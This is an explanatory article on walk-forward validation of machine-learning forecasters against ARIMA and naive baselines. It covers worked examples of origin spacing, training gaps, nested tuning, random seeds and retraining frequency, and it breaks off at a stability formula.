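# Walk-forward validation for learned time-series forecasters, and how they compare with ARIMA

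## What walk-forward validation is

Walk-forward validation tests a forecasting model on past data. An analyst picks a date in the data, fits the model on everything up to that date, and uses it to forecast the days or months that followed. The analyst then compares those forecasts with what happened, moves the date forward, and repeats the process until the data run out. The average error over all the rounds is an estimate of the model's error on future data.

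Forecasters have always needed such tests to compare methods, but the tests matter more for learned models. Older statistical models are small. The best known, ARIMA, predicts a series from a weighted sum of its own past values and past forecast errors. Learned models include gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it), neural networks, and forecasters pretrained on a huge collection of series. These can fit their training data almost perfectly and still forecast badly. Even so, careless testing is common. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, complain that machine-learning papers on forecasting regularly use inadequate benchmarks, and that some of these papers have won best-paper awards.

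### The forecasting problem

Take a shop that records how many loaves it sells each day. Late on Sunday the manager wants forecasts for the next seven days. Sunday is the *forecast origin*, the last date whose data the model may use. The *horizon* is seven, the number of steps past the origin that the forecasts have to cover, and Thursday is step 4. With $t$ for the origin and $h$ for the step, the problem is

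$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(\mathcal{X}_t, \theta)$$

where $\hat{y}_{t+h}$ is the forecast for step $h$, $\mathcal{X}_t$ is all the information available at the origin, $g$ is the form of the model, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the numbers that training sets. $\mathcal{X}_t$ normally contains past sales. It can also contain outside variables such as temperature, and even future values of those variables if the shop already has them on Sunday, as it does for public holidays. It can't contain Monday's sales.

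A learned model is usually trained on short, overlapping pieces of the series. With three past values as inputs, the series 10, 11, 14, 16, 14 yields two examples, one with inputs 10, 11, 14 and target 16, and one with inputs 11, 14, 16 and target 14. Ten observations would yield seven examples, which is far too few to train a neural network.

One solution is to pool the data from many series. A *local model* has parameters fitted to a single series, so a shop with 1,000 products needs 1,000 local models. A *global model* has one set of parameters fitted to all the series, so here it would train on 7,000 rows instead of seven. To forecast bread, the global model still takes only bread's own recent sales as input. The other products' sales affect the forecast through the fitted parameters. Analysts normally fit a separate ARIMA model to each series.

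Two forecasts need no fitting, and any test should include at least one of them. The *naive forecast* repeats the last observed value. If weekly sales were 20, 23, 21 and 25, the forecast is 25 for every later week. The *seasonal naive forecast* repeats the value from the same point in the previous seasonal cycle. If quarterly sales were 40, 55, 70 and 45 in one year and 42, 58, 74 and 47 in the next, the forecast for the third year is 42, 58, 74 and 47.

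The naive and seasonal naive forecasts are serious baselines. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* explains that the naive forecast is optimal for a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus noise, and that the seasonal naive forecast is optimal for the seasonal equivalent. It also cites a finding from several businesses that half of their forecasts did not improve on the naive one. Stock prices and wind speeds are both close to random walks. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that any model that beats the naive forecast on a true random walk has done so by chance.

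### One origin or many

In the simplest test, the analyst splits the series once, trains the model on the earlier part, forecasts the later part, and computes the errors. The original M-Competition (1982), a contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 business and economic series, used this *fixed-origin* design. The organisers held back the last 6 points of each annual series, 8 of each quarterly one and 18 of each monthly one. Forecast Pro, a maker of forecasting software, objects that this yields only a snapshot, because the result can change completely if the origin (the split point) falls just before or just after a dramatic event.

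A *rolling-origin* test, which is another name for walk-forward validation, moves the cut. Ten made-up weekly observations are enough to show the difference:

10, 11, 14, 16, 14, 20, 22, 23, 21, 22

Suppose the analyst wants forecasts three weeks ahead and is choosing between the naive forecast and the drift forecast, which takes the last value and adds the average weekly change so far for each step ahead. A fixed-origin test trains on weeks 1 to 7 and forecasts weeks 8 to 10. The naive forecasts are 22, 22, 22. The average weekly change up to week 7 is (22 − 10) / 6 = 2, so the drift forecasts are 24, 26, 28. The average absolute error is 0.67 for naive and 4.0 for drift, so the naive forecast looks much better.

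A rolling test starts at week 4, then repeats the exercise from weeks 5, 6 and 7, recalculating the average change each time.

| Origin | What happened next | Naive forecasts | Naive errors | Drift forecasts | Drift errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | 14, 20, 22 | 16, 16, 16 | 2, 4, 6 | 18, 20, 22 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Week 5 | 20, 22, 23 | 14, 14, 14 | 6, 8, 9 | 15, 16, 17 | 5, 6, 6 |
| Week 6 | 22, 23, 21 | 20, 20, 20 | 2, 3, 1 | 22, 24, 26 | 0, 1, 5 |
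| Week 7 | 23, 21, 22 | 22, 22, 22 | 1, 1, 0 | 24, 26, 28 | 1, 5, 6 |

Over all twelve forecasts, the average error is 3.58 for naive and 3.25 for drift, so drift is now slightly ahead. The fixed-origin test uses only the bottom row of the table, which happens to fall exactly where the growth stopped. In the rolling test, we can also compare the methods at each step. Drift does better at step 1 (2.5 against 2.75) and step 2 (3.0 against 4.0), and a little worse at step 3 (4.25 against 4.0). These margins are weak evidence, because the twelve errors come from only six actual values, weeks 5 to 10, and so overlap heavily.

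The standard case for moving the origin comes from Tashman (2000), a review of how researchers and software makers test forecasts on held-out data. One reason is that a fixed origin gives only one error for each step ahead, which is almost no evidence. Forecasting further ahead does not fix this, because forecasts at different distances are different problems. The latest few observations may dominate a forecast one step ahead and be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and season matter most. The other reason is that a test should not depend on one phase of the business cycle or the calendar. If a retailer tests a model only on December, the results may not show how it performs in other months.

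Model rankings can also reverse on real data, as they did in the made-up example. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) compared forecasts of airborne particle pollution from XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees, and SARIMA, which is ARIMA with seasonal terms. On a single split, XGBoost was ahead at the short steps. When the origin moved forward month by month, SARIMA did better at all seven steps. This is one case study of one pollutant, so it is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen.

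Near the end of a series, there may be too few observations left to test every step of the forecast horizon. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025), a guide to an R package for such tests, uses an example with 25 observations, eight origins and a horizon of three. If the origins run from observation 15 to 22, every step gets eight forecasts. If they run from 17 to 24, the model has two more observations to train on at each origin, but the last two origins cannot reach step 3, so the test has eight forecasts at step 1, seven at step 2 and six at step 3. Having fewer forecasts at the later steps can be a reasonable trade-off for more training data when the series is short.

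A fixed origin is still useful because it is quick, and it suits competitions, where the organisers can keep the test values secret to prevent cheating. Hewamalage and colleagues accept that one origin per series may be enough for competitions whose series end on different dates, presumably because the series together then cover many calendar periods.

Forecast charts are easier to misread when the origin moves. A one-step naive forecast, which repeats the previous day's value, traces the real series one day late. It looks very accurate on a plot because the eye notices the small horizontal gap between the lines and misses the vertical gap, which is the error. From a fixed origin, the same method draws a flat line that looks wrong even on a random walk, where no method can do better.

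Shuffled k-fold cross-validation, the usual test in machine learning, splits the observations at random into k groups and tests the model on each group after training it on the others. With a time series, the model therefore trains on data from after the dates it has to predict. Neighbouring observations also tend to resemble each other, which can make the score too optimistic, although the method is defensible for some models of stable series.

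### Updating and retraining

When the origin moves forward, the analyst has to decide how the model uses the new observations. Tashman distinguishes *updating*, which feeds in the new data but keeps the parameters fixed, from *recalibrating*, which estimates the parameters again, either from scratch or by continuing the earlier training. Most people now call recalibrating *retraining*.

The drift forecast shows the difference between updating and retraining. At week 4 its single parameter, the average weekly change, was 2. At week 5 the series dipped to 14. An analyst who only updates starts from 14, keeps the average change of 2, and forecasts 16, 18, 20. An analyst who retrains recomputes the average change as (14 − 10) / 4 = 1 and forecasts 15, 16, 17, as in the table. The real values were 20, 22, 23, so retraining made the forecast worse here, because a one-week dip halved the estimated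 trend. With more data, a single dip would hardly change the estimate.

Statisticians usually refit ARIMA at every origin, since fitting a small model to one series takes little time. Machine-learning practitioners mostly feed new data to a trained model and retrain it occasionally. Refitting a boosted-tree model every time is impractical when data arrive every five minutes. Recurrent neural networks carry an internal state from one observation to the next, so even updating them without retraining means running them through the whole series to rebuild that state.

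None of this is built into the models, though. The statistician Rob Hyndman, in a post republished by R-bloggers (2011), gives code that refits an ARIMA model of drug sales every month, and a variant that applies the fitted model to the longer series without re-estimating anything. In the air-pollution study, the researchers chose the form of the SARIMA model once, on data from 2017 to 2019, and then only updated it.

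For single series, Tashman recommends recalibrating the model, arguing that this makes the test more efficient and reliable. Forecast Pro instead keeps the original coefficients throughout its rolling test. The test should refit the model as often as it will be refitted in use, because a score from a model refitted every day is a poor guide to the performance of one refitted twice a year.

### Where the names come from

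Armstrong and Grohman (1972), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting*, used walk-forward validation before it had any of its current names. They compared three ways of forecasting US air travel. Using data through 1962, they forecast each year from 1963 to 1968, then added the 1963 figures and forecast 1964 to 1968, and so on until they had used the data for 1967. That gave 21 forecasts per method, six of them one year ahead and one six years ahead. Their econometric model, whose parameters they kept fixed throughout, had an average error of 5.8 percent, compared with 19.3 percent for extrapolating the growth rate of the previous ten years and 28.1 percent for the expert judgement of the Federal Aviation Administration. They concede in a footnote that they built their model after the events it was forecasting, a weakness that all tests on past data share to some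 degree. They did not expect this to contaminate the results seriously, because neither was an expert on air travel.

Makridakis (1990), in *Sliding simulation*, turned the test into a way of choosing models. He ran several methods in parallel and, for each step ahead, picked the one with the best out-of-sample record. On 111 series from the M-Competition, this beat the contest's best method by a large margin. Tashman's review then established much of the vocabulary that forecasters use today, including fixed and rolling origins. Hyndman prefers "time series cross-validation" because he sees the procedure as the natural counterpart of leaving out one observation at a time in ordinary data. Researchers who work on data streams, where observations keep arriving, call it "prequential" or "test-then-train" evaluation, in which each new observation first tests the model and then trains it. They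 use the running error partly to detect changes in the process behind the data.

The term "walk-forward" comes from trading. Pardo presented walk-forward analysis as a check on trading rules in a 1992 book, which he revised as *The evaluation and optimization of trading strategies* (2008). A trader might find the moving-average length that earned the most over months 1 to 3, apply it to month 4, then search again on months 2 to 4 and apply the new best length to month 5. The combined results from month 4 onward are the rule's record. The practice became so common that, according to the portfolio textbook chapter *Backtesting with Historical Market Data*, "backtest" now usually means a walk-forward simulation.

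Pardo's version re-optimises a strategy at every stage and judges it by trading results, whereas the forecasting version scores predictions by how far they are from the actual values. The two can lead to different conclusions, because a price forecast that is badly wrong about the size of a move can still make money if it gets the direction right, and one with a smaller average error can lose money after trading costs.

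## Setting up the test: origins, windows and horizons

Before fitting any model, the analyst has to decide how long the test period should be, how far apart to place the origins, how far ahead to forecast, how much history to train on, and when to tune. Tashman complained in 2000 that researchers had never formally analysed such choices, which made studies of forecasting accuracy hard to replicate and compare.

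Suppose a shop has three years (1,095 days) of daily sales. It needs forecasts for the next 28 days and retrains its model every week. The analyst puts the first origin on day 710, the next on day 717, and so on up to day 1,067, the last day with 28 days of data after it. That gives 52 origins and 1,456 forecasts, with 52 errors for each step ahead.

### Length of the test period

The shop's test covers days 711 to 1,095, or 35 percent of the series. A rule of thumb in SAS's *Rob Hyndman on time series cross validation* (2016) is to test on at least one full horizon and on the latest 20 percent of the data, which would be 219 days here. The shop's test is 385 days long so that the origins span a whole year and the score covers every season.

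A longer test period gives a more precise average error but leaves less data for training. If errors behave similarly over time, doubling the test period shrinks the standard error of the average by about 30 percent. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) proves that when all training data come before the test data, the share of the series in the smallest training set and the share covered by tests can't add up to more than one. The shop is exactly at this limit, since its smallest training set of 710 days and its 385 test days add up to the full 1,095 days. Moving the first origin back to day 346 would double the number of origins to 104, but the first model would then train on less than a year of sales and could not learn a yearly pattern.

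Li also shows that such a test is somewhat pessimistic. The shop will train its final model on all 1,095 days, but the average test origin is around day 888, so the average tested model has 19 percent less data. Complex models tend to gain more from extra data than simple ones, so the test tends to favour simple models. If a neural network loses narrowly to ARIMA, the analyst should check whether the difference shrinks at later origins. That check is imperfect, because the later origins also fall in a different season.

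### Spacing of the origins

Placing origins closer together produces more forecasts, but hardly any more days to test them on:

| Days between origins | Origins | Forecasts | Different days forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 358 | 10,024 | 385 |
| 7 | 52 | 1,456 | 385 |
| 28 | 13 | 364 | 364 |
| 56 | 7 | 196 | 196 |

When the spacing is shorter than the horizon, the forecast periods overlap. Origin 710 covers days 711 to 738 and origin 717 covers days 718 to 745, so they share 21 days. A snowstorm on day 735 would affect the errors of four origins. Only every fourth origin, or 13 of the 52, can be kept if the forecast periods must not overlap. In a more extreme example from the documentation of Nixtla, which makes forecasting libraries, two 14-observation tests start one step apart and share 13 observations.

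Forecast errors from different origins can be correlated even when each step is analysed separately. If sales were a random walk, the naive forecast's error at step 28 would be the sum of the 28 daily changes after the origin. Two origins a week apart would share 21 of those changes, so their errors would have a correlation of 21/28, or 0.75. At step 1 the errors would share no changes. The 52 errors at step 28 therefore carry much less information than the 52 errors at step 1, and a significance test has to account for the correlation.

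Weekly origins are still better than 13 origins spaced 28 days apart. A 28-day schedule could start on day 710, 717, 724 or 731, and each start would give a different average error. The weekly test averages over all four schedules and matches what the shop does. Spacing the origins further apart than the horizon leaves some days with no forecast, which makes sense only if each fit takes a lot of compute.

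When the origins are closer together than the horizon, forecasts overlap, and the same date appears several times in the table returned by *backtesting.validation.backtesting_forecaster*, a Python function in spotforecast2_safe for running these tests. The analyst should save the origin and the step with every forecast, because the date alone does not identify it.

Weekly spacing ties each forecast step to one weekday. If every origin is a Sunday, step 1 is always a Monday and step 6 is always a Saturday. If Saturday sales are hard to predict, the errors at steps 6, 13, 20 and 27 will be high whatever their distance from the origin. Something similar probably happens in the worked example in *Fixed window approach* (Häußer, 2026), which forecasts hourly electricity prices 24 hours ahead from origins 24 hours apart. For Germany, one simple benchmark has an average error of 4.50 euros per megawatt-hour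 at step 4 and 9.06 at step 10. But step 4 is always 3 a.m. and step 10 is always 9 a.m., when prices may be harder to forecast. If the shop always forecasts on Sundays, the weekday alignment is realistic and the analyst can leave it alone. To separate the effect of distance from that of weekday, the analyst can space the origins six or eight days apart, so that they move through the week.

### Horizon

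The horizon should come from the decision that depends on the forecast. SAS gives the example of a business that can't change its supply or demand over the next two weeks, so it cares about the forecast three weeks ahead. If the shop has to order stock 14 days in advance, steps 15 to 28 matter and a good score at step 1 is little use.

Testing further ahead than necessary wastes data. With a 90-day horizon, the last weekly origin would be day 1,004, and only four forecast periods would fit without overlapping. A longer horizon also removes recent data from the training set of any model that forecasts the whole horizon at once.

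### Expanding or rolling window

With an *expanding window*, the model trains on all the data up to the origin. With a *rolling window*, it trains on a fixed length of recent data, so each move forward drops some of the oldest observations. At origin 710, an expanding window and a 710-day rolling window cover the same days. At origin 1,067, the expanding window covers days 1 to 1,067 and the rolling window covers days 358 to 1,067.

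More data usually help, so the expanding window is the default for a short series. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend it there, and note that the choice matters little for methods such as exponential smoothing, which already give old observations little weight. They think a rolling window may help learned models that take only recent values as inputs. Nothing in those inputs shows whether an example is from three years ago or last week, so the model treats both alike. The better window for a changing series depends on the kind of change.

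A rolling window can also make results easier to interpret. Ye (2026), in *Calibration Bets on the Past*, tested neural forecasters of stock volatility on each year from 2018 to 2025, always training on seven years of data. Because the training length was fixed, differences in results between test years couldn't have come from the amount of training data, as they could with an expanding window.

The main risk with a rolling window is that it will be too short. Suppose each of the shop's training examples uses the previous 56 days as inputs and the following 28 days as targets. At origin 710, an expanding window contains 627 usable examples and a 365-day window only 282. The shorter window also holds at most one example of each time of year, which is too little to distinguish a yearly pattern from a one-off event. As a compromise for short series, Hewamalage and colleagues suggest letting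 the window expand at first and then fixing its length. The analyst can also tune the window length.

If a series is stable and its old data are as relevant as its recent data, that is a reason to use an expanding window, which keeps the old data. The *Tutorial* for temporalcv, a Python package that builds these splits, mistakenly gives the same reason for using a rolling window.

### The training cut-off and the gap

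At origin 710, the model must not train on any target from after day 710. This rule is easy to break when the model forecasts many steps ahead.

Suppose the model forecasts all 28 days directly, meaning that it takes recent sales as inputs and produces 28 numbers in one go. A training example whose inputs end on day $s$ has targets on days $s+1$ to $s+28$. For all of those to be available at the origin $t$, we need

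$$s + 28 \le t$$

so at origin 710 the last usable example has inputs ending on day 682.

| Inputs end on day | Targets | Usable at origin 710? |
|---|---|---|
| 681 | 682 to 709 | Yes |
| 682 | 683 to 710 | Yes |
| 683 | 684 to 711 | No, one target is in the future |
| 709 | 710 to 737 | No, 27 targets are in the future |

An example with inputs ending on day 709 is unsafe for training even though all its inputs come before the origin. Its targets run up to day 737, and days 711 to 737 are among the days the test will score.

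The 27 examples with inputs ending on days 683 to 709 form the *gap*. Leaving them out removes only about 4 percent of the 654 examples that would otherwise be available, but they are the most recent ones, so losing them may hurt more than their number suggests if the series is changing. The shop would not have these examples in real use either, so it is right to exclude them.

The model can still use data from inside the gap as inputs, so at origin 710 it may forecast from sales on days 655 to 710. *Meteorology-driven Causal Nowcasting of Fugitive Landfill Emissions from Measured Coupling Timescales* (2026), a study of gas leaking from a landfill, tested its model this way on 13 consecutive weeks with an expanding window of 15-minute readings. Training stopped 96 hours before each test week, and the model used the readings in between only as inputs to the first forecasts. Ye did the same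 with yearly splits, assigning each example to the training, validation or test years by the last day of its target, while letting its 64 days of inputs reach back across the boundary.

The size of the gap depends on how the model produces its forecasts. If the analyst trains 28 separate models, one for each step, the model for step $h$ can use inputs ending up to day $710 - h$, so the 28-step model has 27 fewer training examples than the one-step model. A *recursive* model forecasts one day ahead, treats that forecast as an observation, and repeats this until it reaches day 28. It trains only on one-day targets, so it can use inputs ending on day 709. ARIMA normally forecasts this way, so it can learn from more recent examples than a direct 28-day model can, and a fair test should preserve this advantage.

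Splitting software may leave no gap by default. In scikit-learn's widely used *sklearn.model_selection.TimeSeriesSplit*, the gap is zero unless the analyst sets it, and the splitter in temporalcv leaves a gap only if the analyst supplies the horizon. Scikit-learn also measures the gap in rows, so if the analyst stacks 1,000 products in one table with a row per product per day, a gap of 27 rows covers a small part of one day. Filtering on the last target date of each example is safer than counting rows.

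If the analyst forecasts more often than they refit the model, the cut-off depends on the date of the last fit. For example, skforecast, another Python library, can forecast every 24 hours while refitting only every 14 or 30 days. A model fitted on day 710 and still in use on day 724 has a cut-off of day 682 on both dates.

### Tuning before each origin

Learned models have many *hyperparameters*, which are settings that training doesn't determine, such as tree depth, learning rate and input window length. If the analyst runs the whole walk-forward test for each of 50 combinations and reports the best score, the test data have helped to choose the model and the score is too good. Li estimates that the best of $N$ equally good settings can look better than it is by up to about $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ standard errors of the score, which is 2.8 for 50 settings.

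*Nested tuning* avoids this. At each origin, the analyst runs a smaller walk-forward test on the data before that origin and picks the settings that do best there. At origin $o$, with $K$ inner origins, the choice is

$$\hat{\lambda}_o = \arg\min_{\lambda} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} E_j(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is a candidate setting and $E_j(\lambda)$ is its average error at inner origin $j$. For the shop at origin 710, four inner origins on days 598, 626, 654 and 682 give validation forecasts that run from day 599 to day 710 without overlapping. The cut-off applies here as well, so the fit at inner origin 598 can only use examples with inputs ending by day 570. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a forecasting application, removes the same number of rows before every validation fold for this reason.

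The analyst then refits the model with the chosen settings on all the examples allowed at the outer origin and forecasts once. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to such designs, adds that the analyst should decide in advance how to break ties, for instance in favour of the simpler settings. Because the chosen settings may differ between origins, the final score measures the whole procedure, including the tuning, rather than any single group of settings. It excludes the inner errors.

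Choosing between kinds of model works the same way. If the shop plans to run both XGBoost and a neural network and use whichever has done better lately, the analyst should make that choice inside the loop, before each origin. The analyst can also report both models' scores side by side, but it is a problem to pick the winner after the test and quote its score as an estimate of future error.

*Early stopping* needs the same care. Boosted trees and neural networks train in rounds, and analysts usually stop when the error on a validation set no longer improves. If the validation set is the test period, data from after the origin determines how long the model trains. Instead, the analyst can hold back the most recent data before the origin for validation. Ye did this by training on seven years, using the eighth to decide when to stop, and testing on the ninth. However, the model then never trains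 on the latest year before the test. Alternatively, the analyst can find the best number of rounds on the inner validation periods, then refit with that number on all data up to the cut-off. This uses the latest data, but the best number of rounds may differ slightly on the larger training set.

Nested tuning takes a lot of computation. With 20 candidate settings, four inner origins and 52 outer origins, the shop would need 4,160 fits for tuning alone. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024), a paper on how tuning distorts error estimates, points out that people who tune by hand often can't repeat the process at each origin because they don't remember exactly what they tried.

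Tuning once, on the data before the first origin, and then freezing the settings needs less computation: 80 fits instead of 4,160. It also avoids leakage, since every tuning observation comes before every test observation. Ye chose the network settings this way, training on 2009 to 2015 and validating on 2016, before the first test year of 2018. However, settings chosen on 710 days may be too conservative for a model that later trains on 1,067. Retuning every 13 weeks would be a reasonable compromise for the shop, requiring four rounds of tuning and 320 fits. As with retraining, the test should follow the schedule that the shop will use.

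Global models may have to forecast series that are missing from the training data, such as sales of a new product. To test this, *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) holds out whole series in the outer loop and tunes on a later stretch of the remaining ones. A test that only moves the date forward would not measure this, because the model would already have trained on the past of every series.

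### Random seeds

A neural network's initial weights and the order of its training examples are random. The *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices. Two seeds can give noticeably different forecasts from the same data and settings.

*Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) reports how much one neural forecaster's error varied across five training seeds on several standard datasets. On one electricity-transformer dataset, the squared error 96 steps ahead averaged 0.385, with a standard deviation across seeds of 0.004. At 720 steps the average was 0.468 and the standard deviation 0.013, nearly 3 percent of the error. On a weather dataset the standard deviation was never above 0.001. A 2 percent lead from a single run could therefore be luck on one dataset and real on another, and telling which requires running several seeds.

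The analyst should choose the seeds before the test, run all of them at each origin, and report the average error and its spread across seeds. Five seeds at 52 origins mean 260 final fits. If that is too many, the analyst can run one seed at most origins and five at a few to see how much the seed matters. Picking the seed with the lowest test error is the same mistake as picking hyperparameters on the test data. Ten seeds at 52 origins give 520 scores, but all of them rest on the same 385 days of sales, so extra seeds don't add test data.

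Whether the analyst averages the errors or the forecasts also matters. Averaging the forecasts of five networks usually beats any one of them, since some of the random variation cancels out. This is a legitimate method, but the combined forecaster is a different model that takes five times as much computation to train. If the shop will run a single network, the relevant number is the average error of single networks.

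### The whole loop

The procedure below is for the shop, with an expanding window and five seeds. An "example" is a set of inputs with its 28 targets, and "fit" includes any scaling or other preparation that uses the data.

```
H = 28
for origin in 710, 717, ..., 1067:
    data = days 1 to origin        # rolling: days origin-709 to origin

    # tune, using only data up to the origin
    for setting in candidate settings:
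        for inner in origin-112, origin-84, origin-56, origin-28:
            model = fit(setting, examples whose targets end by inner)
            record error on days inner+1 to inner+H
    best = setting with the lowest average error

    # refit on everything allowed, then forecast
    for seed in 1 to 5:
        model = fit(best, examples whose targets end by origin, seed)
        forecast days origin+1 to origin+H
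        save origin, step, date, seed, forecast

    make and save baseline forecasts for the same days

match forecasts to actual sales and compute the errors
```

The baselines belong inside the loop so that they use the same origins and data as the learned model. Matching forecasts to actual sales comes after the loop, so that nothing in the loop can depend on the test errors.

### A published example with five test blocks

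Research papers often refit far less frequently than the shop does. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski, 2026) tests whether the mood of financial news helps forecast volatility, meaning how much prices fluctuate, for eleven US stocks. It uses data from 2000 to 2022 and forecasts 1, 5 and 22 trading days ahead.

For each stock and horizon, they set aside the first 252 complete rows, about one trading year, for tuning. They kept another 63 for calibrating a model that combines other models' forecasts. They split the rest into five consecutive test blocks of nearly equal length. With $n$ rows numbered from zero and a horizon of $h$, the blocks start and end at

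$$b_0 = 315 + 2h, \qquad b_k = b_0 + \left\lfloor \frac{k(n - b_0)}{5} \right\rfloor, \quad k = 1, \dots, 5$$

with block $k$ running from row $b_{k-1}$ to row $b_k - 1$. The 315 is 252 plus 63, and the $2h$ pays for two gaps, one after the tuning rows and one before the first test block.

Before each block, the researchers dropped the last $h$ rows and refitted every model once with an expanding window and once with a rolling window of 252 rows. Within each block, they updated the models without refitting them. For Apple at a one-day horizon, the first expanding window has 316 rows, and the first test block covers 1,034 trading days, from June 2002 to July 2006.

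The gap is sound, and both window types face the same test dates, so any difference between them comes from the training data. The weak points are the tuning and the refitting. For the 22-day horizon, Lis and colleagues chose among 108 XGBoost settings using three inner splits, the smallest of which had only 41 training rows. In the rolling version, a model trained on one year of data then forecast about four years without refitting. The tree-based models did much worse than the naive forecast, but Lis and colleagues caution that this result applies to their schedule of early tuning and rare refits, not to tree-based models in general. They also used a single seed, 42, for every model with a random element, so it's impossible to tell from their results how much of the error was due to chance in training.

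## How often to retrain

The shop's test fits the model at all 52 origins because the shop plans to retrain every week. The test would need 13 fits if the shop planned to retrain every four weeks, and one if it planned to train only once. Between fits, the model still uses each new week's sales as input, but its parameters stay fixed until the next fit.

| Retraining schedule | Fits | Fits with five seeds | Age of the oldest model used |
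|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 52 | 260 | 0 days |
| Every four weeks | 13 | 65 | 21 days |
| Never | 1 | 5 | 357 days |

A walk-forward test should retrain the model as often as it will be retrained in use, because a model retrained once a year may do worse than a test with weekly retraining suggests. Published comparisons should therefore give their retraining schedule. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) trains new models every month on two of its datasets, holding back the latest month for validation and training on everything before it. By the end of each test month, the newest training observation is two months old.

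An analyst who saves all 52 weekly models can score less frequent retraining schedules without any extra training. For a four-week schedule, the model fitted on day 710 also forecasts from days 717, 724 and 731. Grouping the errors by model age then shows how quickly forecasts worsen as a model ages. But the schedule is a setting like tree depth, so the analyst should choose it using data from before the first forecast origin or report the scores for every schedule.

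### Accuracy with less frequent retraining

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten retraining intervals, from every week to never, on two retail sales datasets. M5 contains daily sales of Walmart products, and Zanotti used the 28,298 series with at least two years of data. VN1 contains weekly sales of 15,053 products from 46 retailers, mainly online sellers. The ten models, all global, were linear regression, four tree-based models and five neural networks. Random forest and LSTM, a recurrent network, took too long to run on M5, so only the other eight have results there.

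The test covered a full year with an expanding window. The forecast origin moved forward every day for M5, with forecasts 28 days ahead, and every week for VN1, with forecasts 13 weeks ahead. Between fits, the models received the new sales data but kept the same parameters. Zanotti never retuned the hyperparameters.

The table gives some of the M5 results. The point error is the square root of the ratio of the forecast's mean squared error to that of a naive forecast on the training data. The quantile loss scores probabilistic forecasts, which give a range of outcomes, including levels such as the sales that demand should exceed on only 5 percent of days, which retailers use to set safety stock. Lower is better for both measures.

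| Model | Point error: weekly | Every 30 days | Never | Quantile loss: weekly | Every 30 days | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.736 | 0.245 | 0.247 | 0.254 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.252 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.282 | 0.276 | 0.272 |
| Multi-layer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0.263 | 0.266 | 0.277 |
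| N-HiTS (a neural forecaster) | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.807 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.279 |

Point errors hardly changed on M5, and no model's point error rose by as much as 5 percent on either dataset, even without retraining. Quantile losses were more sensitive to how often the models were retrained. On M5 they rose by at most 5 to 6 percent without retraining and by less than 3 percent with monthly retraining. On VN1, quantile loss without retraining rose by about 12 percent for two neural networks and about 9 percent for random forest. When Zanotti retrained the two networks every four weeks, their loss rose by only about 1 percent.

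Some models on VN1 did better with less retraining. The point error of N-HiTS fell 15 percent, from 1.705 with weekly retraining to 1.451 with none. This is strange, because more recent training data should not make a well-trained model that much worse. Zanotti had no reference hyperparameters for VN1, and several models seem to have trained badly. Linear regression had an error of 7.6, about five times that of the perceptron, and two networks scored exactly 1.960 at every retraining interval. The M5 results are better evidence for someone with a well-tuned model.

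Zanotti also looked for the best retraining interval for each series. For point forecasts it was typically 3 to 4 weeks on M5 and 8 to 10 weeks on VN1. For probabilistic forecasts it was about 2 weeks on M5 and 4 weeks on VN1. Zanotti chose these intervals after seeing the errors. The VN1 figure for point forecasts is also close to what picking an interval at random would give, since the ten intervals tested there have a median of 7 weeks and a mean of 12.5.

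### Computing time

Zanotti says monthly retraining saves about 75 percent of computing time. That is roughly right for VN1, where the saving was 61 to 75 percent depending on the model, and for linear regression and the boosted trees on M5, where it was about 70 percent. For the neural networks on M5, it was only 25 to 38 percent.

The difference arises because the timings include forecasting as well as training. With daily origins over a year, weekly retraining takes about 49 fits. Zanotti's timings for XGBoost are consistent with about 300 seconds per fit plus 900 seconds for all the forecasting, so training takes almost all the time. The perceptron's timings are consistent with about 145 seconds per fit plus 10,500 seconds for all the forecasting. Retraining it less often saves little time because forecasting takes up most of the total.

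Zanotti estimated costs for a retailer the size of Walmart, with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, assuming cloud computing at $3.50 per hour. Retraining XGBoost weekly would cost that retailer about $530,000 a year, retraining monthly about $152,000, and never retraining about $40,000. At the same rate per series, the shop with 1,000 products would pay about 50 cents a year for weekly retraining. Its main costs are staff time and checking the new models. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system at the bank ING that retrains monthly, partly because every new model needs a lot of validation before deployment.

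Retraining takes more computation when a forecast combines several models, because each one needs refitting. In Zanotti (2025), *The cost of ensembling*, combinations of two or three models were often nearly as accurate as larger ones, and retraining less often reduced computation with little loss of accuracy.

### Forecast stability

Suppose on day 710 the shop forecasts sales of 40 loaves for day 735, and a week later it forecasts 46 for the same day. The second forecast may be better, but the shop may already have ordered flour. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) uses the term *vertical stability* for how close forecasts for the same date are when they are made from different origins. In an example from *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (2026), a seller of perishable goods orders three periods ahead. If a later forecast is higher, the extra units cost more, and if it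 is lower, the seller pays a penalty to cancel.

Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured this with the symmetric mean absolute percentage change:

$$\text{sMAPC} = \frac{200}{m}\sum_{t}\frac{|b_t-a_t|}{|a_t|+|b_t|}$$

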